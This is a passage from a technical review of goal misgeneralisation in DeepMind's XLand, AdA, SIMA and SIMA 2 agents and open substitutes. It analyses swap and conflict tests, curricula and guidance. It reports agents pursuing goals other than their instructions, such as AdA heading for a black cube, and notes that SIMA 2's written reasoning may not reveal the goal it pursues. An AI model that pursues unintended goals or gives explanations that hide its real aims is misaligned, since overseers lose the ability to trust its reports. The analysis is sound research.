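In principle, the filter could even create links between goals and scenes. An agent that always takes the yellow sphere does no better than the control in eight out of nine "hold" tasks, so the filter would reject those as too hard and leave only the tasks its habit solves. But the filter also rejects tasks that the agent reliably solves, so the yellow-sphere tasks would soon disappear as well. And the thresholds were loose at the start of training, when beating the control in one episode out of ten was enough to keep a task. If the agent occasionally took another object, tasks with that object as the goal would stay in its training, and it could learn from them.

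In later generations, the filter selected harder tasks, with more competitive games, stronger opponents and fewer options per goal. The drop in options matters most here because it increases the gain from reading the goal, though nobody designed the filter to have this effect. When a goal has one option instead of three, an agent that guesses which object to hold without reading the goal succeeds one time in nine instead of one in three, so the gain from reading the goal rises from 2/3 to 8/9.

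### Scores and ablations

The researchers trained five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations earned reward whenever their goal changed from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again. An agent with the goal "hold the purple sphere" therefore earned the most by repeatedly picking it up and putting it down. This encouraged the agents to explore, but it taught them to treat the goal as a condition to switch on and off. The later generations earned the ordinary reward for keeping the goal satisfied.

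Stooke and colleagues report three measures on held-out tasks. Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward. The other two are percentiles of a normalised score, which compares the agent with the best known mixture of trained agents for the same goal. A tenth percentile of 82% means the agent reaches at least 82% of that mixture's score on nine tasks out of ten.

| | Participation | Tenth percentile | Median |
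|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation is weak evidence that an agent follows its goal, because an agent counts as participating if it is rewarded on one of 900 steps. In the hand-written task "Stay Where You Spawn", for example, it earns a point at the start just by being there. The rise in the tenth percentile is much better evidence. Most of the tasks in which the agent never scored were impossible for humans too, because they required making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The final agent also averaged 585 points on 42 hand-written tasks. No task allows more than 900 points, so the agent earned at least 65% of the best possible score.

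The researchers then removed parts of the method and compared the tenth percentiles after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight separate agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. In a separate run, removing only the task filter lowered performance by about 65%.

These ablations changed the training method and the network, but no run removed the goal input. The 30% loss indicates that the attention module helps an agent learn, but it does not measure how much the trained agent relies on its goal. The large effect of the filter suggests that the choice of training tasks matters more than the number available, since without the filter the agent learned far less from the same vast goal space.

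### Changing the goal mid-episode

During training, XLand agents kept the same goal for a whole episode. To test what happens when the goal changes partway through, Stooke and colleagues sampled 500 tasks from the test set in which each goal consisted of a single relation. They lengthened the episodes by half, to 1,350 steps, and the other players stood still throughout. For the first 450 steps, the agent had one goal, and the researchers ignored its score. They then gave it a different goal and measured its performance over the remaining 900 steps.

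For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent on the same games but erased its memory when the goal changed, so that it started on the second goal as if the episode had just begun. The two versions scored almost exactly the same, so spending 450 steps on the first goal did not make the agent noticeably worse at pursuing the second.

Equal scores with and without memory are weak evidence on their own, because a goal-blind agent would also score the same in both cases. The researchers plotted the scores of an agent acting at random as a reference, but that agent is easy to beat because it is clumsy as well as goal-blind. The better evidence is that the worlds contain all the objects a goal can name, so a goal-blind agent would do badly on most "hold" goals, while the trained agent does well on held-out tasks in general. Together, these results make it very likely that changing the goal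 changes what the agent does.

After 450 steps, the agent has usually had time to see where many of the objects are, so remembering the episode should have helped it reach the second target sooner. But the version without a memory did just as well, so if memory did help, something else must have cancelled the benefit.

The experiment is a swap test, not a conflict test. The goal changed while the world stayed the same, but nothing in the world pointed away from the new goal. The other players, whose movements might have misled the agent, did nothing. The closest thing to a contrary cue was the agent's own recent behaviour, which had always fitted its current goal in training. An agent that relied on this cue would have kept pursuing its old goal. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent avoided this error because the network keeps its memory separate from the goal. This is plausible,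 but they did not repeat the experiment with the simpler network.

Two of the hand-written tasks make up a smaller swap test. In both, the agent sees a yellow cube on the left and a black cube on the right, and has to choose a path that takes both cubes out of sight. The target is the black cube in one task and the yellow cube in the other. The agent earned reward in both, which suggests it was not just favouring one colour or side. But the researchers report only whether it ever scored, so it may have gone the wrong way first.

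### What diversity left in place

The program that builds XLand's worlds keeps only connected areas, so during training an agent could always get out of any place it could get into. More goals or worlds from this program could not have changed that. Stooke and colleagues hand-designed some tasks in which a chasm lies between the agent and the object it has to reach. The agent can cross only by building a ramp from other objects, and if it falls in, it cannot get out. The agents fell in and stayed there for the rest of the episode. With one narrow gap, an agent scored at least once, but it never scored when the gap was wider.

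This behavior looks much more like a wrong assumption about the world than a wrong goal. An agent whose goal is to be near the object, and which has never encountered a place it could not leave, would behave this way. The proxy goal "reduce the distance to the object" would also lead it into the chasm, but an agent with that proxy would have lost reward in the many training worlds that required detours. The proxy does fit one result, in which the agent never reached a cube that it could see but could not walk straight to, although it managed a similar task where the target was a floor.

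A further experiment could separate the two explanations by training the agent briefly in worlds with chasms, but only on goals about cubes, and then testing it on goals about spheres. If the agent had lacked only the knowledge that chasms can trap it, it should now avoid them whatever its goal.

The agent also never solved a hand-written task in which it had to lead another player, who followed it everywhere, to a particular floor. It failed because it would have had to discover by experiment that the other player was following it. The task filter probably contributed. Putting another player on a given floor was nearly always impossible, so an agent would rarely have beaten the control on such a task, and the filter would have discarded it. The agent can therefore have had little practice with these goals, although the goal space contained them.

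Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent on the easier version of this task for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, and it learned to lead the other player to the floor consistently. The agent was therefore capable of the task by Shah and colleagues' definition, but nothing in the description of its failure suggests that it was pursuing another goal. It seems to have had the right goal but known too little about how other players behave.

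Training also left the agents with a habit of removing any player who was holding an object named in their goal, whatever that player intended. This makes sense in a competitive game, but in a cooperative one the other player may be bringing the object to the right place. Training concentrated on competitive games from the third generation on, so the habit probably helped more often than not. Here again the agents pursue the goal they were given but act on a mistaken expectation, in this case about other players' intentions.

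The agents' growing tendency to avoid conflict is harder to classify. Stooke and colleagues placed two agents in a room with a purple sphere and a yellow sphere at equal distances. The first agent earned reward for putting either sphere on the orange floor, and the second for putting the yellow one on the grey floor, so the first could avoid a contest by taking the purple sphere. The researchers saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at regular points during training and played every pair 1,000 times. The more training an agent had, the more often it chose the purple sphere against a copy of itself, but its average score didn't necessarily improve.

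Here the agent makes a consistent choice that earns it nothing extra, which resembles a preference of its own. The choice doesn't conflict with the given goal, because either sphere satisfies it. When an instruction allows two options, something other than the instruction must determine which one the agent picks. Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied this situation in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, using a simple environment where the goal input could express some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain why they chose one over another. Subtle features of the environment may have influenced the choice.

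A growing preference for purple would be a simpler explanation, since the experiment used one world and one colouring, in which the uncontested sphere was always purple. A growing preference for the option that appears first in the goal would also have produced the same result. Repeating the test with the colours exchanged would have ruled out a preference for purple.

Evidence from a different game counts against both preferences. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with spheres, the other player always held the yellow one. The final agent could have earned reward by picking up the purple sphere, which nobody else wanted, but it stole the yellow sphere and fought to keep it. It also scored in tasks that forced it to compete, such as one where both players needed to hold the same cube on different floors. Its advantage over the reference players was greatest in the more competitive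 games. Whatever made it choose the purple sphere in the first game did not stop it from competing when its goal required it.

A test of conflict between the agent's preference and its instruction would give it a goal with one option, "put the yellow sphere on the orange floor", and leave the purple sphere within easy reach. If the agent took the purple sphere anyway, it would be following its preference over its instruction, and so pursuing the wrong goal. None of the reported behaviours meets this standard.

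The distinction between a wrong goal and a wrong assumption is clearest for an agent that plans, and it is uncertain whether XLand's agents do. DeepMind notes that their behaviours "often appear to be accidental" even though they occur consistently. *Searching for Goals* tried to make a much smaller agent in a toy open-ended environment pursue different goals by changing its internal states. This partly worked for quick reactions that depended on the goal, but the paper found no long-range reasoning that could be redirected this way. If XLand's agents are similar, "the agent assumes it can't get trapped" is shorthand for a habit of heading for the target that training never penalised. The goal input could then select the right habit every time, but the agent would still end up at the bottom of the chasm.

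## The Adaptive Agent: stated goals and hidden rules

XLand's agents mostly pursued their given goal and failed where the world behaved in an unfamiliar way. DeepMind's next project varied how the world behaves as well as the goal. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand 2.0, an extended version of the same simulation. AdA still receives its goal as an input, but it often has to experiment to find out how to reach it.

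### Rules that change objects

XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects it names disappear and the listed objects appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come within a metre of each other. If the list is empty, the objects named in the condition disappear and nothing replaces them.

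Designers can show the agent a rule, hide it, or reveal only that it exists. They can also mask one object wherever it appears in the rules, or mask the relation. With the relation masked, the agent knows which objects matter but not whether it has to hold them, bring them together or look at them.

XLand 2.0's goals are much simpler than XLand's "and/or" formulas. Each is a single relation (near, touching, holding or seeing) or its negation. Objects come in four shapes and three colours, so by a rough count a single player can receive about 560 goals. Bauer and colleagues estimate that there are at least 10^40 tasks. Almost all of that variety comes from the rules and objects, so XLand 2.0 is mainly a test of diversity in how the world works.

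### A task with a dead end

The researchers wrote 30 single-player test tasks by hand. In one, Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains no black cube. One of the two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys objects the agent needs to create it. The terrain has drops the agent can't climb back up, and the agent sees little of the world at once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid make the cube, while a yellow sphere and a black pyramid destroy each other. The goal does not specify which objects to combine. An agent that tries the black pyramid first loses the sphere and cannot make the cube until the world resets. It can avoid that pair in the next attempt if it remembers what happened.

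With only one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and came across either the solution or the dead end. With more attempts, it collected the right objects more efficiently. In the last of eight attempts, its score was close to that of a copy that had trained further on the hand-written tasks. Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven exploration", though a policy that tries untested pairs and repeats whatever worked would look much the same.

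### Why colour carries no lasting value

To build a task, the generator draws a random goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to obtain the goal's objects. The world starts with the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten distractor objects that the chain doesn't use. The generator then adds dead ends, which are rules that use up ingredients or distractors and produce only more distractors.

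A black sphere can be the goal in one task, an ingredient in the next and useless in a third. Swapping black and yellow throughout a task gives another task that the generator is just as likely to produce, so neither colour is worth more on average. The same holds for the shapes, apart from any differences in how easy they are to handle. In Brown and Young's mazes, valuing red crosses helped an agent that had trained on them. In XLand 2.0, a lasting preference for black spheres brings no extra reward on average, and it reduces reward whenever it draws the agent away from its goal.

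Other regularities survive because of how the generator builds tasks. Only the useful chain of rules leads to the goal, so an agent that can see the rules could often identify the object it needs by finding the longest chain, without reading its goal. The goal's objects normally don't exist at the start, so "make something new and pick it up" would approximate many goals fairly well. The great majority of tasks also require lifting objects. The researchers wrote a task called Push, Don't Lift, in which hidden rules destroy anything the player lifts, so the player has to push the cubes.

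### Learning within an episode

AdA learns by meta-reinforcement learning, which means that it trains on many tasks so that it can use its memory to learn a new one. An episode now consists of one to six trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. The network's weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement from one trial to the next must come from memory.

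The agent also sees the reward it earned in the previous step, which was hidden from agents in XLand. It needs the reward to learn from its experiments, but seeing it also makes the goal input less necessary. Suppose the goal is to hold one of four objects, and a trial is long enough to try two. An agent that reads the goal succeeds in every trial. A goal-blind agent with a good memory succeeds in half of all first trials and in every later one, because it knows which objects it has ruled out. If an episode is equally likely to have any number of trials from one to six, the goal-blind agent succeeds in about 86% of trials. Reading the goal then raises the success rate by only 14 percentage points, compared with 50 if every episode had a single trial.

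AdA makes no measurable use of one of its other inputs, the number of trials remaining, which could help it decide how much to explore. Although it received this input in every training episode, its first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one trial and episodes of eight. Bauer and colleagues suggest that ignoring this input may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged its use by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

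### How the curriculum chooses tasks

The researchers compared three ways of choosing training tasks. Uniform sampling draws tasks at random without filtering them. No-op filtering, a version of XLand's task filter, chooses tasks by comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing. Prioritised level replay, which the minimax-regret experiments also used, trains on an archive of high-regret tasks. Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling, and prioritised level replay did best, especially in later trials.

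The two methods would treat a misread goal differently. No-op filtering accepts a task only if the agent's scores vary across ten attempts. An agent that always goes to the wrong object scores zero every time, so the filter discards the task that would have exposed its mistake. Prioritised level replay estimates regret from errors in the agent's predictions of future reward during the last trial. If the agent expects reward from the wrong object and gets none, the error is large and the task is likely to stay in the archive. If the agent has learned to expect none, the error is small and the task drops out.

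### More tasks, larger networks

Bauer and colleagues also compared two pools of training tasks. A task combines a world with a game, which is a goal with its rules. The curriculum runs each task it admits for 30 episodes. If trials and episodes have average lengths, the 25 billion training steps in this experiment cover roughly a million tasks. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on that figure.

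| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks | Uses of each world | Uses of each game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million | about 300 | about 25 |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion | about 25 | 2 or 3 |

Both pools contain far more tasks than the agent can use, but the agent sees the same worlds and games much more often in the small pool. Agents trained on the large pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The effect was clearest at the 20th percentile of scores and greater for a larger network. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool.

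This result is direct evidence that diversity helps, probably because it makes memorising what particular objects do in particular games less useful. But the result does not show that more goals help, because the experiment varied the number of rule sets and worlds. There are only about 560 goals, so even the small pool would contain each one about 90 times on average.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced 4,000 varied worlds with an empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the main part of the network had more than 42 million parameters. With varied worlds, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million. The number of tasks was similar, which suggests that the kind of variation mattered. The evidence is limited, however, because the agents had learned from different teachers and the researchers tested each group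 on its own kind of task.

For its first four billion steps, the new agent imitates the choices of an earlier, smaller agent, called its teacher. This method is known as distillation. A network whose main part had 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million without a teacher, but clearly better with one. Larger networks and longer memories improved scores for the same amount of experience, especially on the hardest tasks, but for the same amount of computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters.

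### Held-out tasks and human players

AdA's scores improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. With one trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt did not make it worse on its first attempt at new tasks.

The researchers also recruited 100 people, who practised on 23 tasks and then attempted the 30 hand-written ones. On average, about 19 people attempted each combination of task and number of trials. The median scores of AdA and the human players rose at a similar rate with more trials. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable, because the human players reported lag. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps in XLand 2.0, so the result is about how quickly it adapts to a new task in a world it already knows well.

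People solved some tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, two objects have to come close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. AdA failed this task even when given a successful human demonstration. Tasks that require such a tool are extremely rare in its training. AdA also struggled to learn from demonstrations that involved three or more rules, often remembering only some of them. These failures look like missing skills or limited memory rather than pursuit of a rival goal.

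### A preference for the black cube

One failure does look like the pursuit of another goal. Two of the hand-written tasks use the same world and no production rules. The goal is to reach a yellow cube on the right in one task and a black cube on the left in the other. The agent can see its target at the start, but not when it has to choose between two paths. The pair is a swap test, although Bauer and colleagues don't call it one.

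When AdA had few trials, it scored lower when its goal was the yellow cube than when its goal was the black one. Recorded paths show it heading for the black cube when its goal was the yellow one. The researchers infer that training biased it towards either black cubes or objects on its left. After a human demonstration in the first trial, it went to the yellow cube and scored nearly optimally. AdA therefore meets both of Shah and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralisation, because it had the skill to reach the yellow cube and its behaviour fits a different goal, either "reach the black cube" or "take the left path".

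A more innocent explanation is that AdA forgot where the yellow cube was and took a default path. Swapping the cubes would show whether the bias is towards a colour or a side, and keeping the target in view would test the memory explanation. The gap appeared only when AdA had few trials, which suggests that it corrects itself when it sees that the black cube earns no reward. The sphere-visiting agent that followed an anti-expert could also see its reward but never corrected itself.

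If the bias concerns colour, its origin is puzzling, because the generator gives no reason to prefer black. A network may acquire a preference by chance early in training and keep it if it seldom lowers reward much.

### What a conflict test would have to change

The main experiments with AdA do not include a conflict test, but its training suggests several worth running. The goal never changes during a training episode, so whatever earned reward in one trial also earns it in the next. An agent could read its goal in the first trial, then ignore it and repeat whatever worked. To detect this, experimenters could give AdA three trials with the goal "hold the black cube" and then change the goal to "hold the yellow cube" without clearing its memory.

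XLand's agents coped with a change of goal mid-episode, but that result may not carry over to AdA. XLand's agents could not see their reward, and their network's memory did not receive the goal. AdA's network combines the goal, the image, the previous reward and its other inputs before passing them to its memory.

Demonstrations could provide another test. AdA never trained with them, yet a demonstration in the first trial improved its later scores. The demonstrator always pursued the stated goal, so we don't know what AdA would do if the demonstrator pursued a different goal.

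Bauer and colleagues also trained a version of AdA on a mixture of single-player and two-player tasks. In the two-player tasks, both players always have the same goal. The partners are earlier copies of the agent and one policy that acts at random, so AdA can learn that a partner may be incompetent, but not that a competent partner may have a different goal. A skilled partner is a reliable guide to the goal throughout training, like the helper who always stands beside the requested object.

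### Open versions of XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers built substitutes. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the system of goals and production rules in a two-dimensional grid world that runs millions of steps per second on a single graphics processor. It includes sets of up to three million tasks, with up to 18 rules per task. By default, the agent sees neither its goal nor the rules and has to infer both from its reward, so there is no goal input to swap.

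Even after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA's, their baseline agent remained far from optimal on the most varied set. They also left some types of goal out of training and tested the agent on tasks with those goals. It had learned to search for the familiar types and was poor at discovering the new ones, performing much worse on them even in the simplest set.

A preliminary experiment did give an agent its goal and rules. The agent trained on 65,536 tasks and was tested on 1,024 new ones. It could solve simple tasks, but not optimally, and its 20th-percentile score was close to zero. The experiment does not show whether the low scores came from failing to read the goal or from failing to carry out a long chain of rules.

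Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, recorded agents learning 28,876 tasks in the same grid world, about 100 billion steps in all. They first trained an agent on 65,000 tasks with the goal and rules as inputs, then masked these inputs and recorded its progress as they trained it further on one task at a time. The masking resembles an ablation test. They list as a limitation that many recordings start with a high reward, which suggests that the agent often did well without being given its goal. That is plausible in a single room, where an agent can satisfy a simple goal by trying everything.

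They used the recordings to train a model to continue an agent's learning history, hoping it would learn new tasks the same way. The model improved with experience on simple tasks, but its performance fell as the number of rules grew. They also point out that every task has the same structure, a tree in which each rule supplies objects for the next.

In *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues take the opposite approach to goals. They generate tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles with different shapes, motors and thrusters, but the goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one while keeping it away from red ones. The agent receives no goal input, and each colour means the same thing in every puzzle, so training would not prepare it for a puzzle in which it had to touch red.

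The researchers tested whether the trained agent follows its target. They placed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the scene, at a random horizontal position, and recorded where the agent moved the object it controlled. The best it could do was wait directly underneath. It did this well with a car and a thruster-powered craft, less well with a snake, and worst with randomly generated bodies. This shows that the agent responds to the position of a fixed kind of target, which is a much weaker ability than following a changing instruction.

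In Kinetix, varied training also helped an agent overcome a misleading reward. Besides the reward for success, the agent earns a small bonus for bringing green closer to blue. In one hand-made level, a car has to back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts and became reliable after a little further training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened in only two of their 74 hand-made levels.

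Prioritised level replay and ACCEL, two regret-based methods that had worked in small mazes, did no better than random levels in preliminary experiments. They therefore chose levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it never solves scores 0. This filters out impossible levels, but it would also filter out a level that the agent always fails because the agent pursues the wrong goal.

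## SIMA and SIMA 2: instructions in video games

XLand's task generator could pair almost any goal with almost any arrangement of objects. DeepMind trained its next instruction-following agents on recordings of people playing video games, who choose their goals by looking at the screen. SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) receives an instruction in ordinary English, such as "go to your ship", sees the same picture as a human player, and acts through the keyboard and mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) describes SIMA's training on recordings from research environments and commercial games, including Valheim, where players gather resources and build shelters, and Goat Simulator 3, where the player is a goat that wreaks havoc.

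SIMA's goal space consists of whatever the players' instructions happened to mention, not a list written in advance. It covers far more kinds of activity than XLand's four relations, but each scene has a much narrower range of likely goals.

### Recorded play and its labels

The researchers collected most of the recordings in two ways. Some people played freely, then rewatched their play and wrote instructions that would have led to it (Google DeepMind, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments*, 2024). Others worked in pairs, with a "setter" who watched the screen and gave instructions and a "solver" who carried them out. SIMA learned to imitate the players' key presses and mouse movements, given the screen image and the instruction.

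In free play, the instruction depends on the scene because players do what suits the moment. A player with an axe beside a tree usually chops it down, and the label then reads "chop down the tree". "Leave the tree and walk to the lake" becomes a label only if a player did that. In *SIMA 2*, the technical report on SIMA's successor, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) note that labels written afterwards are also "not causally tied to the player's intent". Suppose a player sets off for a house, stops to pick berries and walks on, then labels the whole clip "go to the house". The stop then counts as part of going to the house, so an imitator learns to stop for berries that nobody asked for.

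Paired play removes this fault, since the instruction comes before the actions and causes them. But the setter sees the same scene as the solver and asks for things it offers, so the scene can make the instruction predictable. Suppose setters ask for wood 90% of the time when the player has an axe and stands beside a tree, and solvers always obey. A policy that ignores the instruction and always chops would then succeed 90% of the time in that situation, even though the instruction fully determines what the solver does.

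Two features of SIMA's data strengthen the incentive to read the instructions. A commercial game can show hundreds of objects at once, so a scene seldom suggests just one activity. SIMA also trained mainly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, and short demonstrations strengthen the incentive more than long ones.

Abi Raad and colleagues wanted "an accurate and unconfounded mapping between language and behavior". They filtered out poor recordings and gave more weight to useful ones. They don't report how well the image on screen predicts the instruction, which they could have measured by training a model to guess the instruction from the opening frame of each recording.

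### Strengthening the instruction at run time

SIMA combines networks pretrained on other data with networks trained from scratch. One pretrained model matches details of images with text, and another predicts the next frames of a video. The researchers trained both further on game recordings. The networks trained from scratch combine the pretrained models' outputs with the instruction and a memory of earlier steps, and choose the next eight actions at once. During training, SIMA also learns to predict whether it has completed its goal.

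While the agent is playing, the researchers add a step called classifier-free guidance, which originally served to make image generators follow their text prompts more closely. The program computes the agent's preferences twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ(π(image, language) − π(image, ·)).

Here, π is the network's scores for the possible actions, before it converts those scores into probabilities. The dot marks the missing instruction, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. If λ is 0, the agent follows its learned policy without guidance.

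In a hypothetical example of this effect, an agent standing among berry bushes is told to "go to the house" and has to choose between picking berries and walking on.

| | Score for picking | Score for walking | Chance of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| With the instruction | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| With guidance, λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

The instruction moves each score by one point, which is too little to overcome the agent's habit of picking berries. Guidance moves each score another point in the same direction, and the agent now usually walks.

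If the network's probabilities match the recordings, Bayes' rule implies that the difference in the brackets measures how strongly an action suggests the instruction. Many players pick berries whatever they have been asked to do, so picking berries is poor evidence that the instruction was "go to the house". Guidance therefore favours actions that distinguish this instruction from the others people received in similar scenes.

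Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. Without guidance, it performed noticeably worse, though still significantly better than an agent with no language input. This suggests that imitation alone gave the instruction some influence, but less than the tests required. Even a perfect imitator would have this problem, because it would also copy the players when they strayed from their instructions. Guidance also often widens the gaps between scores, so the agent acts less randomly. This might help with any task and could explain part of the gain. The researchers could check this by making an unguided agent's choices less random by the same amount.

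Guidance can only amplify the influence an instruction already has. If a policy has learned to go to the helper's object whenever a helper is present, its scores in that scene are the same with and without the instruction, so λ multiplies a difference of zero. Guidance also amplifies misreadings of the instruction. If an agent treats "purple sphere" as "purple", guidance will send it to purple objects more reliably, including purple cubes.

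### How the researchers scored SIMA

The evaluation covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments. In the research environments, a program could check directly whether the agent had completed a task, such as lifting a green cube. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, programs detected on-screen text, such as a message that the player had collected wood. People who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged the remaining tasks from video, usually with five judges per recording. The judges had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

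The researchers knew that an agent can sometimes work out its goal without the instruction, for example when a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. They recommend scenes that allow many different actions, and ideally several instructions from the same starting state, which amounts to a swap test. Many tasks in the research environments also contain distractor objects, and an agent fails at once if it touches one. In other tests, a new instruction interrupts the agent partway through a task.

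Distractors and interruptions are good tests of whether the agent reads its instruction. Interruptions also require the agent to drop a goal it is already pursuing, as the change of goal in XLand did. But Abi Raad and colleagues give no separate scores for either test, so we can't tell whether SIMA handled them better or worse than ordinary tasks.

### What other games contributed

The researchers compared SIMA with specialist agents, each trained on recordings from a single environment. SIMA did 67% better on average across the seven environments, and its advantage was statistically significant in each one. Learning to follow instructions in one game evidently helps an agent follow them in another.

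The effects of diversity and quantity are hard to separate here because SIMA learned from each specialist's recordings and from all the others, which gave it both more data and more varied data. Comparing SIMA with a specialist trained on an equal number of hours from one game would separate the two, but collecting that many hours for every game would be expensive. The 67% is also a relative figure. SIMA still failed many tasks, especially in the commercial games, and both kinds of agent might have shared the same habits.

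The researchers also trained agents on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. According to Google DeepMind's chart, these agents reached roughly 90% of the specialists' performance on average. They could follow instructions such as "go down the hill" and pick up an object by its colour, because colours look alike across games and the left mouse button usually grabs things. They fell short on skills specific to one game, whereas the specialists were weaker on common skills.

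Part of this transfer may come from the vision models, which in some cases had already trained on images from the held-out game. They had not trained on images from Goat Simulator 3, and the agent trained without that game performed about as well on it as the specialist trained only on it. But that specialist was a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers had little data from the game and had to stop its training early.

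These results are evidence against one crude form of spurious correlation, in which an agent memorises which activity goes with which familiar place. Those memories would not have helped it in a new game. But subtler habits can transfer along with the agent's understanding of words. An agent that tends to approach the nearest resource can do so in any game that has resources, and this will often match its instructions.

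### An agent without instructions

For the ablation test, the researchers trained an agent on the same recordings but gave it no language input in training or testing. It reached just above 30% of the specialists' performance, and its deficit was highly significant in every comparison. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere.

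On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, the agent without language succeeded in 11% of the tasks, SIMA in 34%, and experienced human players in 60%.

Because this agent also trained without instructions, its score is an estimate of how well a policy trained on these recordings can do without knowing the goal. SIMA scores about three times as high in No Man's Sky, so most of its successes there depend on reading the instruction. The low score of the agent without language also confirms that the tasks were well designed, since few of them could be solved by doing what people usually do.

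The results don't establish that the agents follow an instruction when it conflicts with a strong cue in the scene. Suppose that in 30 of 100 tasks, the scene strongly suggests a different activity from the one requested. One agent ignores its instruction in those 30 tasks, but follows it in the other 70 and succeeds in 34 of them. Another always tries to follow its instruction but is clumsy, and also succeeds in 34 of the 100. Both would score 34%, and both would do far worse without language instructions.

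SIMA's evaluation does contain some mild conflicts between instruction and habit. When the agent without language gathers resources and SIMA walks to the place it was told to reach, the instruction has overcome a common habit. This must have happened fairly regularly, since SIMA often succeeds where the other agent fails. But the overall score doesn't show whether SIMA's failures are concentrated in scenes where the agent is strongly inclined to do something else.

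A single score doesn't show why a player failed. Some human players opened the starship menu first when told to recharge their mining beam, and the judges counted this as a failure, though the players were probably neither disobedient nor incompetent. The judges were already watching videos of SIMA, so they could also have recorded whether an agent that failed had skilfully done something else. This would have helped to separate goal misgeneralisation from clumsiness.

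### A language model that plays

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* introduced an agent built on Gemini, the company's family of general AI models. Bolton and colleagues further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version, on a mixture of gameplay and non-game data. The non-game data helped it keep its existing abilities. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user.

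Most of the gameplay data came from people, who again played freely or in pairs. The researchers also gave players specific instructions from prepared starting points. Gemini models added further labels. For a small number of successful recordings, the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue to go with the actions. Bolton and colleagues call this "bridge data" because it connects what the agent writes to what it does.

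SIMA learned its words from scratch, so it could understand only the vocabulary of its training labels. SIMA 2 overcomes this limit with Gemini's knowledge of language. It went to a red house when the user asked for the one coloured like a ripe tomato, and it followed instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emojis, although the instructions in its gameplay training data were all in English. A policy that told instructions apart by an accidental cue, such as a particular letter, could not have done this. But the understanding came from Gemini's general training, so it is not evidence that training on many game goals teaches an agent what words mean.

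Understanding an instruction is not enough to carry it out. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 2 had to learn how to act from recordings in which people mostly did what suited the scene, so it could understand a request perfectly and still tend to do something else.

SIMA 2's written reasoning may not reveal which goal it is pursuing. Gemini Pro wrote the training examples to fit actions that had already succeeded, so SIMA 2 learned to give explanations that match its behaviour. If it went to a campfire out of habit, it could probably still produce a sensible reason for going there.

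### Reinforcement learning on suggested tasks

After imitation learning, SIMA 2 trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could verify. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a test of success. To create most of the tasks, the researchers placed people in random game states and asked them to explore nearby and suggest several tasks that a player could complete from there. They added more by running the verification programs on recordings of human play to find when a player had achieved a goal, then pairing that goal with a nearby state. They discarded tasks that people could not finish in time.

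The two sources give the policy different incentives to read the instruction. If people suggest four equally likely and incompatible tasks for a state, a policy that ignores the instruction succeeds at most a quarter of the time. If a state's only goal is the one a player pursued in a recording, the policy gains nothing from reading it there. People's suggestions made up the main body of tasks, so the overall incentive was probably strong, although Bolton and colleagues do not report how many tasks shared a state.

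People's suggestions have their own bias toward obvious actions. Someone who finds a chest will probably suggest opening it, and is unlikely to suggest walking past it to stand by an unremarkable rock. Training on several sensible suggestions for the same state teaches an agent to choose among the obvious actions, but gives it little practice with less obvious requests.

The researchers gave extra rewards in some tasks to improve instruction-following and controllability. The report does not show how much difference these rewards made, because it contains no comparison without them.

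### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

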